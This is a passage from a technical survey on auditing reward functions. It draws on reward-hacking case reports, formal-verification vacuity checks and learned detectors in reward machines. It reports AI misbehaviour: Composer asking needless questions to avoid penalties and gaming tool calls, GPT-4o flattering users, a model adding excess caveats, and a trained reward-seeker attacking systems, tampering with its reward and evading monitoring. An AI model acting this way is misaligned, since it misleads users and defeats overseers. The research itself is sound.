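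The method therefore checks the groups with the fewest passes first, until it has used its budget. It also gives a caught hack a lower reward than an ordinary failure. In one environment, a pass received 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5. The lower reward matters when every pass in a group is a hack. If the caught hacks received 0.5, all the answers would score the same and the policy would learn nothing from the group. With −2.5, training pushes the policy away from the hack as strongly as it would have pushed towards it had the hack not been caught.

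Li and colleagues tested this on programming problems, starting from a model that cheated in 24% of its answers. When they could check up to a third of the passing answers, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps. When they checked random groups instead and applied the same penalty, the cheating rate was 36% to 52% late in training, and they used about twice as many checks. In a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, the method came within about two percentage points of the accuracy achieved by checking every passing answer, while using 28% as many checks.

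Both experiments used small models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and their results rest on the assumption that the stricter check is reliable. For the programming problems, that check was the full test suite, a kind of reward in which the other audits found many loopholes.

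## Case reports of reward hacking

Case reports of reward hacking describe agents that are already using the kind of loophole an audit looks for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had gathered around 60 such examples by 2020 (*Specification gaming*), and AI companies have since published accounts of reward hacking in models they released to the public.

Knowing where the fault was in each case helps in comparing symbolic and learned rewards, because the location determines who could have seen the fault in advance. The fault can be in the rule itself, the measurements the rule uses, the surrounding software, the human judgments behind a learned reward, or the way a neural network generalises.

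### The rule itself

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as its reward. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

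A reader of the scoring rule could have seen that it does not reward progress along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would still reflect the goal of finishing the race. That assumption might have held on a different course, for instance one where the targets did not reappear, so a reader also needed the map to know that circling would score higher than racing.

There is a standard way to rule out this kind of loophole. Krakovna and colleagues classify the targets as a shaping reward, which pays for intermediate steps to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In that case, each state has a number called its potential, and the agent earns only the change in that number:

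```
shaping reward = γ · potential(next state) - potential(present state)
```

Suppose the potential is the percentage of the course completed, with no discounting (γ = 1). A boat that goes from 40% to 50% earns 10, and one that drifts back to 40% loses 10, so every full circle earns 0. Under the actual reward, each circle in the lagoon earned points. An auditor with the rule and the map could look for such circles without training an agent. OpenAI suggested using demonstrations or human feedback to prevent the problem, but did not report a repaired reward.

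A more recent case involves Composer, a coding model that the company Cursor trains partly on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) explains that part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to a user's code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This would have made edits rare if left unchecked, but the developers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

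The post doesn't give the formula, but suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher even when the request is clear. An auditor can find this loophole on paper by calculating the reward for an agent that makes no edits.

### What the rule measures

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Stacking earned a reward of 1. To help the arm learn, they added a reward of 0.25 for grasping the first brick, which the program detected by checking whether the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table. They wrote that this "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

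The agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. A sceptical reader could have questioned the stated assumption, but confirming the suspicion would have meant checking how the program located the brick, because the choice of reference point was a detail of the measurement. The labelling function in the coffee errand is a weak point for the same reason.

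The rule also had a flaw. Some agents held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

A readable reward can be compared with an agent's behaviour, and in a later account of this case, that comparison exposed an error in the description of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in a post that the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face. In the comments on DeepMind's copy of the post on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked why the robot hadn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised that face further. A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 centimetres, and that the post needed correcting.

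### The software around the reward

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Its developers originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The discarded examples earned no positive reward either, so invalid calls probably became more common because penalties made other responses to hard tasks less likely. The developers fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Someone who read only the reward function would have missed the mistake, which was in the step that chose which examples reached it.

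Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model hacking coding tests during training. To create a task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must reimplement the feature so that the program's tests pass. In one task, the model recovered part of the deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. In another, it reconstructed a missing interface from compiled code. The loophole was in the files around the tests, so the tests themselves could have been flawless. It is debatable whether the second trick is cheating, because a programmer might do the same at work.

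Software mistakes can also feed the wrong information to a reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that misconfigurations caused some runs to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts the share of faulty environments at 8%. It speculates that reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward would probably have revealed the problem. If the samples were drawn uniformly across environments, the chance of missing every faulty one would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. This audit works equally well for a neural reward model because it requires reading only the reward's inputs.

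### Human judgments

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known case involving the learned reward of Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This fooled the raters, so the reward network may have learned their preferences perfectly. If it did, comparing its scores with their choices would not have revealed the problem.

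The developers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. A written rule that checked the object's height would also have prevented this trick, although the Lego brick case shows how such a rule can fail.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, making the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

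Someone who read the list of reward signals could have predicted the direction of this effect, and people at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The size of the effect was harder to predict because each change had looked beneficial on its own. Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

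OpenAI released the update anyway because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. But such trials also rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. Within days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had promised changes to the training methods as well.

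### Generalisation

A reward network can also go wrong even when every judgment it learns from is right. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. A program made the comparisons using the true score, so they contained no human error. In the Atari game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The network had captured only part of the true reward, because early clips don't show the situations that a better player reaches. The remedy was to collect comparisons throughout training, as in their main experiments.

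OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned them in 76.2% of the datasets.

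OpenAI doesn't say whether a rule, a written rubric or a neural network produced this reward, though a hand-written rule favouring goblins seems unlikely. Even a perfect understanding of the reward would have revealed only part of the problem. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped to spread the habit. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

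Anthropic saw similar spread in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that never mentioned one, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

Reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour than odd notes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) follows up a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on broader misalignment that emerges from reward hacking in production training. In a later Anthropic experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with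 its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, though the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. Anthropic reports that the same model before this training, and several of the company's released models, misbehaved less. An auditor who reads a leaky coding test might find the leak, but would see nothing in the test to suggest that a model trained on it might carry out cyberattacks.

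### What a reader could have seen

| Case | Where the fault was | Could a reader of the reward have named it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Rule | Yes, but not how well circling paid | None reported |
| Composer's questions | Rule | Probably | Changed the reward |
| Lego brick | Measurement | Only the doubtful assumption | None reported |
| Composer's broken calls | Software | No | Counted them as failures |
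| Composer's leftover files | Software | No | None reported |
| Simulated hand | Human judgments | No | Added depth cues |
| GPT-4o | Human judgments and the balance of signals | The direction, but not the size | Restored the old version, added tests |
| Pong rallies | Reward network's generalisation | No | Collect comparisons throughout training |
| Goblins | Reward of unknown form, then the policy's generalisation | Unknown | Removed the reward, filtered the data |

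The third column probably overstates how well readers can spot loopholes, because a loophole is much easier to see once an agent has used it. The boat game's scoring rule fits in one sentence, yet OpenAI's researchers still expected the agent to race. A fairer test is to write down a prediction before training, as Arunkumar and colleagues did when they predicted that explanations would be padded.

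Sorting the cases is also partly a matter of judgment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts hacks by what the policy exploits, and it counts camera-angle tricks like the simulated hand's as exploiting the environment, whereas the table lists that hack under errors in the raters' judgments. Krakovna and colleagues discuss the boat as a case of bad shaping and the brick as one of an incomplete goal, although the brick's reward was also a shaping reward.

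### What the lists leave out

Krakovna and colleagues built their collection from existing lists and contributions from other researchers, who are more likely to submit a surprising failure than a dull one. Nobody counted the rewards that worked, so the 60 examples give no failure rate. Anthropic's account comes closer to giving one, reporting that the company flagged more than 10% of its production environments during a freeze on changes in April 2026. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, and the company found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its automated monitors.

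A more important gap for comparing the two kinds of reward is that loopholes found by reading rarely become case reports. If a colleague had pointed out that the boat earned nothing for finishing, OpenAI might have changed the reward, and there would have been no incident to describe. Lists of incidents therefore understate, by an unknown amount, how often reading catches loopholes.

The lists also omit faults that nobody noticed, which probably makes learned rewards look better than they are. People noticed the goblins because goblins are funny. If a reward had slightly favoured the word "however", the habit might have spread just as far without anyone investigating. When OpenAI looked further, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics.

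Finally, rewards with apparent loopholes that do no harm seldom make the lists. To compare human feedback with a written reward, OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for a simulated robot's backflip:

```python
return backroll * (1.0 + .3 * height + .1 * vel_act + .05 * backslide)
```

Here `backroll` is the speed of backward rotation, and `vel_act` combines the joints' movements with the agent's actions. If the last two terms are zero, a robot that rotates at speed 5 earns 6.5 at a height of 1 and 5.3 at a height of 0.2. Nothing rewards landing upright. A careful auditor would worry that the robot might roll along the floor, but OpenAI reports that it learned to backflip, though less elegantly than the one trained on human feedback. Reading a reward can therefore raise false alarms, which don't appear in lists of failures.

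### Does easy diagnosis favour symbolic rewards?

Faults in written rules and ordinary code have short explanations. Popov and colleagues explain the flipped brick in half a sentence, and one change to the training data fixed Composer's broken calls. By contrast, a week after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could say only that each of several changes "may have played a part". OpenAI first clearly noticed the goblins in November but didn't find their cause until months later. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in its coding tool.

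This is evidence that symbolic rewards are easier to repair, but much weaker evidence that their loopholes are easier to find in advance. After an incident, developers already know the behaviour and only need to find what rewarded it. An auditor working before training must also think of the behaviour, which people often failed to do in the capture-the-flag experiments, even with a short formula in front of them.

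The comparison is also uneven because the brick task had a handful of reward terms, while ChatGPT's training combines many signals. Large collections of ordinary code can be hard to diagnose too. Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt software in which mistakes had accumulated. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately once OpenAI's researchers compared the scores of matching outputs. They could make that comparison because the reward had separate, named components, whether or not anyone could read them.

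The value of easy diagnosis also depends on how much harm the first failure does. The flipped brick wasted some simulation time, and the designers could correct the measurement and train again. With GPT-4o, the failure reached the public before OpenAI understood it, and a quicker diagnosis would not have undone the advice users had already received.

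## The record of formal methods in engineering

For decades, engineers who verify hardware and software have written specifications in temporal logic and similar languages, then used software to prove that a circuit or program satisfies them. A specification that a broken circuit can satisfy has the same kind of defect as a reward with a loophole. These engineers have a longer record than reward designers, and parts of it include failure rates, which lists of reward hacking cases lack.

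### Specifications that pass for the wrong reason

Suppose a circuit shares one printer between several computers. A natural requirement is that every request is eventually granted, which in LTL is

`G(req -> F grant)`

A circuit that never receives a request passes this formula vacuously, even if it has no way of granting one. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa wrote in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, as Gurfinkel and Chechik recount in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). They added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% figure summarises the group's experience with formulas written by professionals and doesn't come from a controlled study.

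Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, describe how to detect such a pass. Once the system has satisfied the formula, a tool replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the system again. If the system still passes, that part played no role in the original pass. The request formula means the same as `G(not req or F grant)`, so the replacements are:

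| Part | Replacement | New formula | If the system still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant | false | G(not req) | no request ever arrives |
| req | true | G(F grant) | grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks |

The same check works on a reward. Suppose a designer rewards the coffee robot for satisfying `G(c -> F o)`, "whenever the robot picks up coffee, it is in the office then or later". A robot that stands in the corridor all day and never picks up coffee earns the full reward. Replacing o with "false" turns the formula into `G(not c)`, which the idle robot also satisfies, so the check exposes the problem. An auditor can run the check without a model of the robot. Ball and Kupferman extend it to a set of test runs and show that it takes only polynomial time if it replaces one occurrence at a time.

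However, a vacuity check only finds parts of a formula that do nothing, so it can't detect missing parts. In the original coffee reward, `F(c and F o) and G(not d)`, replacing c or o with "false", or d with "true", makes the formula false on every run. No robot can therefore satisfy the formula vacuously, so the check doesn't flag the robot that leaves its cup on the corridor floor.

Engineers look for gaps like that by mutating the system and leaving the specification unchanged. Ball and Kupferman describe one measure in which a specification covers a state of the system if changing a variable in that state makes the specification false. Suppose the model of the errand has a variable h that records whether the robot is holding a full cup. Changing h from true to false at the moment of delivery leaves the coffee formula true, so the formula doesn't cover h there. A tool that changes every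 variable in turn would report this even if nobody had thought of an abandoned cup. But it would also report every detail the specification is right to ignore, such as which corridor square the robot used, and a person would have to sort through the list.

Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, developed a check that needs only the formula. One of their examples is

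`G(busy -> F grant) and G(not busy -> F grant)`

The formula requires that a grant eventually follow whether or not the system is busy, so it means only `G(F grant)`. Its writer presumably wanted "busy" to matter. To detect this problem, a tool replaces "busy" with a new proposition x and searches for a run that satisfies the original formula but violates the new one. No such run exists here, so "busy" has no effect on what the formula requires. The search is an ordinary satisfiability problem, so a designer could run it on a reward before any training. Fisman and colleagues expect patterns like this in real specifications, where longer formulas make them harder to see.

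Whether a pass counts as vacuous can depend on the definition of vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that under the original definition, adding unrelated propositions to the model can turn a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

A distributed system runs a service on several computers, which have to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three such systems, all research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They searched for more than eight months, reading the code and running tests.

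| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Specifications | 2 | the server may carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | the build tool reports success after the prover crashes |
| Connecting code | 11 | the server assumes that one read returns a whole request |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is a success for verification. One year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, although Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the counts because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

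The connecting code passes messages and files between the verified program and the operating system. Like a labelling function, it supplies facts that the proof assumes. The tool bugs could have done more damage. IronFleet's build tool did not detect when the prover crashed, so after a crash it reported any program as verified, even one that asserted "false". A separate packaging mistake made the prover crash.

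One of the specification bugs concerns repeated requests. IronFleet's servers keep copies of the same data and act as one. A client that gets no reply resends its request, so the servers have to recognise duplicates. Otherwise, a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to stop the code removing duplicates, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation to take the counter to any value.

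IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification lacked this guarantee, but they didn't consider the omission a bug. They said they already knew about it, and that the consistency property they had set out to prove didn't include the guarantee. They added a comment to the source code. Both sides could read the specification, but they still disagreed about what it should have required.

The other specification bug was a check that could never fail. In a test program for Chapar, a client that saw a new post was supposed to confirm that the post's photo was there too, but it checked the post a second time instead.

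Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to find gaps like IronFleet's automatically. It disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. On three of IronFleet's functions, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to produce a version that no longer removed duplicates but still passed verification.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching gap. Suppose a specification omits 5% of the requirements, and programmers independently get 2% of all requirements wrong. Then only 0.1% of the requirements are both violated and missing from the specification. Reinforcement learning lacks this redundancy, because the policy is trained on the same specification that is supposed to catch its mistakes. If violating the omitted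 requirements raises the reward, the policy could violate all 5%.

### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

Engineers have also replaced the independent programmer with a tool. In reactive synthesis, the tool constructs a controller that provably satisfies a temporal logic specification. Fisman and colleagues mention a common criticism that this only moves the difficulty from writing correct systems to writing correct specifications.

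Few controllers can succeed no matter what their environment does, so these specifications usually require success only if the environment behaves as assumed. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification by making the environment violate those assumptions. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers.

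Their example is a maze of six cells with two robots. Walls separate the two rows except in the middle column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | A's goal | passage | B's goal |
| Lower row | B's goal, B starts here | passage | A's goal, A starts here |

A synthesis tool called slugs controls robot A, which shares a passage with robot B. The specification requires that if B keeps visiting both of its goals for ever, then A keeps visiting both of its own. The designers intended the robots to take turns in the passage, but slugs produced a different strategy. A waits until B has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner, which is one of B's goals, and stays there. B can now never return to that goal, so the "if" part is false and A has satisfied the specification, although it never visits its own goals again. If B hesitates at the start, A parks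 in the passage and blocks it.

A vacuity check would catch this, because A's strategy satisfies the formula even when A's own goals are replaced by "false". The controller causes this vacuous pass, whereas those at IBM were accidents of design.

Majumdar and colleagues fix this by adding a requirement they call non-conflictingness, which means that at every point B must still be able to keep visiting its goals forever. Their algorithm finds the strategy of taking turns, and its running time grows at the same rate as the standard method's.

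The requirement concerns what B could still do, as well as what happens in any one run, so no LTL formula can express it, and a designer can't repair the specification by adding another clause. Requiring both robots to keep visiting their goals wouldn't work either, because A can't force B to move. A designer could forbid particular blocking moves, but would first have to think of them.

This is very close to reward hacking, because in both cases a search over possible behaviours returns one that meets the written objective but defeats its purpose. Majumdar and colleagues write that such controllers satisfy "the letter of the specification but not its intent". But the synthesis tool does not rank blocking above or below taking turns, since both satisfy the formula, whereas training can favour a hack that is easier to learn or yields reward sooner. The tool also works on a model of the system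 and outputs a complete strategy, so engineers can see the blocking before they build anything.

### AI-written code and weak specifications

Language models now write verified programs, often in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each function has a precondition, which states what its inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states what its output must satisfy. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the postcondition for every valid input.

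*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it but give different outputs for the same valid input. In one of its cases, a function should compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but the postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, even though the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

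Their tool first tries to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. If that fails, it mutates the program, keeps the mutants that still pass verification, and runs them on generated inputs until one gives a different output from the original. The crudest mutation, which replaces the whole function with one that returns default values such as 0, alone exposed 69% of the weak specifications in a sample. Zarov and colleagues apply the same test to a reward when they submit constant answers to a training environment.

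Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified functions from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 of them (85%) had weak specifications. The 85% isn't a natural error rate, because the makers of the larger benchmark had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. The specifications labelled strong are more informative. In the larger benchmark's single-function files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the other benchmark, where people had assigned the labels, about 10% (19 of 185) were weak.

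A weak specification can be correct, since a task such as "find any route" has several right answers. Silva and colleagues also found a strong specification that was wrong. It allowed exactly one output for each input, but not the one the task described.

The problem also occurs outside Dafny. One task in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) is to compute the convolution of two lists in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The task's specification fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length satisfies it. A language model translated the task for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and the translation has the same gap.

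A weak specification does more harm when something optimises against it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny solutions to the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had proved little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. The model probably left out postconditions because the example in the prompt had none. Even so, 92.6% of the programs passed the benchmark's tests. Nothing in this setup rewarded the model for exploiting the missing postconditions.

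Vempaty and colleagues also ran a stricter system, which accepts a component only if its postcondition refers to a separately written specification. Of the programs it fully verified, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves. On the second benchmark, the system verified 1,316 programs that passed the tests, but only 41% of them passed further checks, which included running the postcondition on outputs known to be right or wrong.

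Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model with the Dafny verifier's verdict as the main part of the reward. The score on unseen tasks rose steeply, but Tan found that the model was partly exploiting trivial postconditions and helper functions that gave away the solution. Tan removed the tasks with such flaws and trained again:

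| Tasks | Score before training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |

The filtered tasks were also harder, so the gap between the rows reflects difficulty as well as hacking. In a later run, a larger model that could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times solved 31.1% of the filtered tasks. Tan concludes that a verifier removes the need for a learned reward model but moves the work of reward design into the specification.

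The danger is greater when the model writes the specification itself. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models to add specifications to existing code. With a reward for correct syntax and acceptance by the verifier, the acceptance rate rose while the specifications got weaker, because the models left out clauses that the verifier couldn't prove. Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification. Dafny can check this with two implications:

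```
reference precondition  ->  new precondition
reference precondition and new postcondition  ->  reference postcondition
```

If the reference postcondition for the ladder gives the exact number of rungs, "at least 0" fails the second line. The additional reward stopped the decline in strength and reduced acceptance only slightly. But it needs a trustworthy reference specification for every program, and here a language model had written the references.

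*SpecRL* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard for the same kind of training, which gives no reward to a specification that contains an empty clause such as `ensures true`, which any output satisfies, or `requires false`, which no input satisfies. The `requires false` clause creates the same problem as the request that never arrives. Without the penalty, an empty specification that passes can outscore a serious attempt that fails. A ban on those two clauses would still allow "at least 0".

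### What carries over to rewards

The methods for detecting specification errors apply to reward specifications better than the error rates do. A chip's designers have an exact model of the chip, and a request is a signal on a wire, so they have little need for a labelling function. Programs that deal with networks and disks are harder to model exactly, and 11 of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the code at the boundary between the program and its surroundings. That boundary is wider still for an office robot or a web-browsing agent. IBM's 20% also counts only vacuous passes, so it omits incomplete specifications.

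Engineers can also tolerate incomplete specifications, because every property they prove adds some assurance and competent programmers handle much of what the specification omits. IronFleet's programmers, for example, removed duplicates without being required to. A policy has no such habits unless earlier training supplied them. The good record of verified software is therefore weak evidence that equally incomplete rewards would be safe.

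However, a mutant that passes shows only that a loophole exists. Training may not increase the use of that loophole, as with Zhang's leaky test suites.

Some of these methods work on learned reward models too. Mutating the system means changing a behaviour and scoring it again, which is what auditors do with counterfactual pairs. Mutating the specification is much harder, because a neural network has no clause that an auditor can replace with "false". A tool can prove that "busy" makes no difference to any run only if the reward is symbolic. But IronFleet's gap and the abandoned cup are both omissions, not useless clauses, and an auditor has to vary the behaviour to find omissions, whichever form the reward takes.

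## Rewards that combine rules with learned parts

Many practical rewards combine a neural network, which has no clauses, with symbolic clauses that a tool can replace. An automaton may take its facts from an image classifier, a language model may have written the reward's code, or a formula may add up a judge's scores. An auditor can still search or read the symbolic part, but how much this helps depends on what the learned part contributes.

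### Automata with learned detectors

Outside a simulator, a reward machine needs a detector that recognises its propositions in camera images. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. For each proposition it gets a question such as "Is the drawer open?" Its reliability on simulated scenes varied widely:

| Proposition | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
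|---|---|---|
| The agent is on a circle | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| The cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| The drawer is open | 74.6% | 56.3% |
| The window is fully open | 59.0% | 42.8% |

The agent stands on a circle in 4.3% of the images, so a detector that always output "no" would be right 95.7% of the time. The last column is more useful to an auditor than accuracy, because a false "yes" can advance the machine when nothing has happened.

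Suppose the reward machine for the coffee errand is correct, but its detector for c, "picks up coffee", fires on 2% of the steps when the robot picks up nothing. If these errors are random, a robot that walks 20 steps straight to the office has a 33% chance of at least one false c (1 − 0.98^20), and so of getting the full reward without bringing coffee. If it first waits 80 steps in the corridor, the chance rises to 87%. With little discounting, a policy can therefore earn more by waiting.

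A neural network's errors usually depend on what is in the image, which makes them easier to exploit. Suppose the detector fires wrongly on exactly two of the office's 100 squares, where a red fire extinguisher looks like a cup. A test that covers all squares equally still reports about 2%. With the earlier slip rates of 10 in 100 runs with a full cup and 1 in 100 without, the policies compare like this:

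| Behaviour | Steps with a false c | Average reward | Runs that deliver coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the coffee, avoiding the extinguisher | 0% | 0.90 | 90% |
| Walks past the extinguisher to the office in 20 steps | 5% | 0.99 | 0% |

Training favours the second policy. Its error rate per step is only 5%, but every run contains a false c. The 2% average was measured on the auditor's sample of squares, whereas the policy determines which squares appear in its runs. An auditor therefore has to measure the detector's error rate again on the trained policy's runs.

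Parac and Ardon reduce the effect of detection errors by not relying on any single detection. Their method keeps a probability for each state of the machine and updates it using the detector's error rates and what is physically possible. In their example, an agent must reach a red object, and every object has both a colour and a shape. The detector catches 90% of true facts and wrongly reports 5% of false ones as true. If it reports "red" without a shape, the method gives only a 6% probability that the agent has reached a red object. If it reports both "red" and "circle", the probability is 84%.

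This protects against isolated errors, but it treats errors at different steps as independent. Suppose the coffee detector catches 98% of real pickups and the method assumes a pickup occurs on 1% of steps. After one false c, the estimated probability that the robot has no coffee is 67%. A robot that stands by the extinguisher triggers a false c at every step, and the method counts each one as independent evidence. After ten steps, this estimate falls to about 2% (0.67^10), and the robot can collect a reward of about 0.98 at the office.

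Parac and Ardon also flipped labels at random in a task where an agent must visit six objects in order of colour:

| Labels flipped | Runs that put a simple machine in the wrong state | Success with simple tracking | Success with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

Small error rates cause a lot of harm because each run has many steps and several propositions. The probabilities help, but they depend on knowing the error rate. When the method assumed twice the true rate, success barely changed at 2% but fell to zero at 5%.

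These policies learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, so they could not discover the detector's errors by exploring. In a separate experiment, policies that did explore performed as well as policies trained with correct labels, but the detector in that grid made almost no mistakes. Neither experiment shows what happens when a policy can explore and the detector is mediocre.

### Detectors that learn the wrong meaning

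A detector trained without labelled images can also attach the wrong meaning to a symbol. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) give their system a correct automaton but no information about what its symbols look like. The system trains the detector so that the automaton's predicted rewards match the rewards observed in the environment.

Suppose a robot has to fetch both coffee and mail, in either order. A detector that mistakes each for the other still predicts every reward correctly, so no amount of data from this task would fix it. The swap is harmless here, but if a designer reuses the detector in a reward machine that rewards only coffee, the robot will bring the mail.

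Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds all such reinterpretations from the automaton alone. With five symbols, there are 3,125 ways to map symbols to symbols. For tasks that involved visiting items, an average of 27 mappings fit the automaton, including the correct one. For tasks that also prohibited some items, the average was 6. The algorithm took less than a second per task, while checking every mapping separately took about seven minutes. An auditor could run it before training to learn which meanings of the symbols are consistent with the rewards. This check is an advantage of the symbolic part, because a network without an automaton has no symbols to remap.

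Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, also learn the automaton from rewards. They call the result far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact. But the symbols no longer have names, and the experiments compare training rewards without testing whether people can understand the automata. Rewards were almost the same with 5 states as with 30, although 30 states would be much harder for a person to read.

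### Reward machines written by a language model

A language model can also write the symbolic part, which leaves the auditor with a readable specification that no person wrote. Parac and Ardon tested this on 12 tasks described in English, such as picking up a red, a blue and a green ball without ever picking up a box. They ran each task ten times with Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, and compared the results with machines written by experts:

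| What the model had to write | Machines that matched the expert's |
|---|---|
| Propositions, then a machine for each independent part of the task | 114 of 120 |
| A machine for each part, with the expert's propositions | 120 of 120 |
| One machine for the whole task, with the expert's propositions | 87 of 120 |

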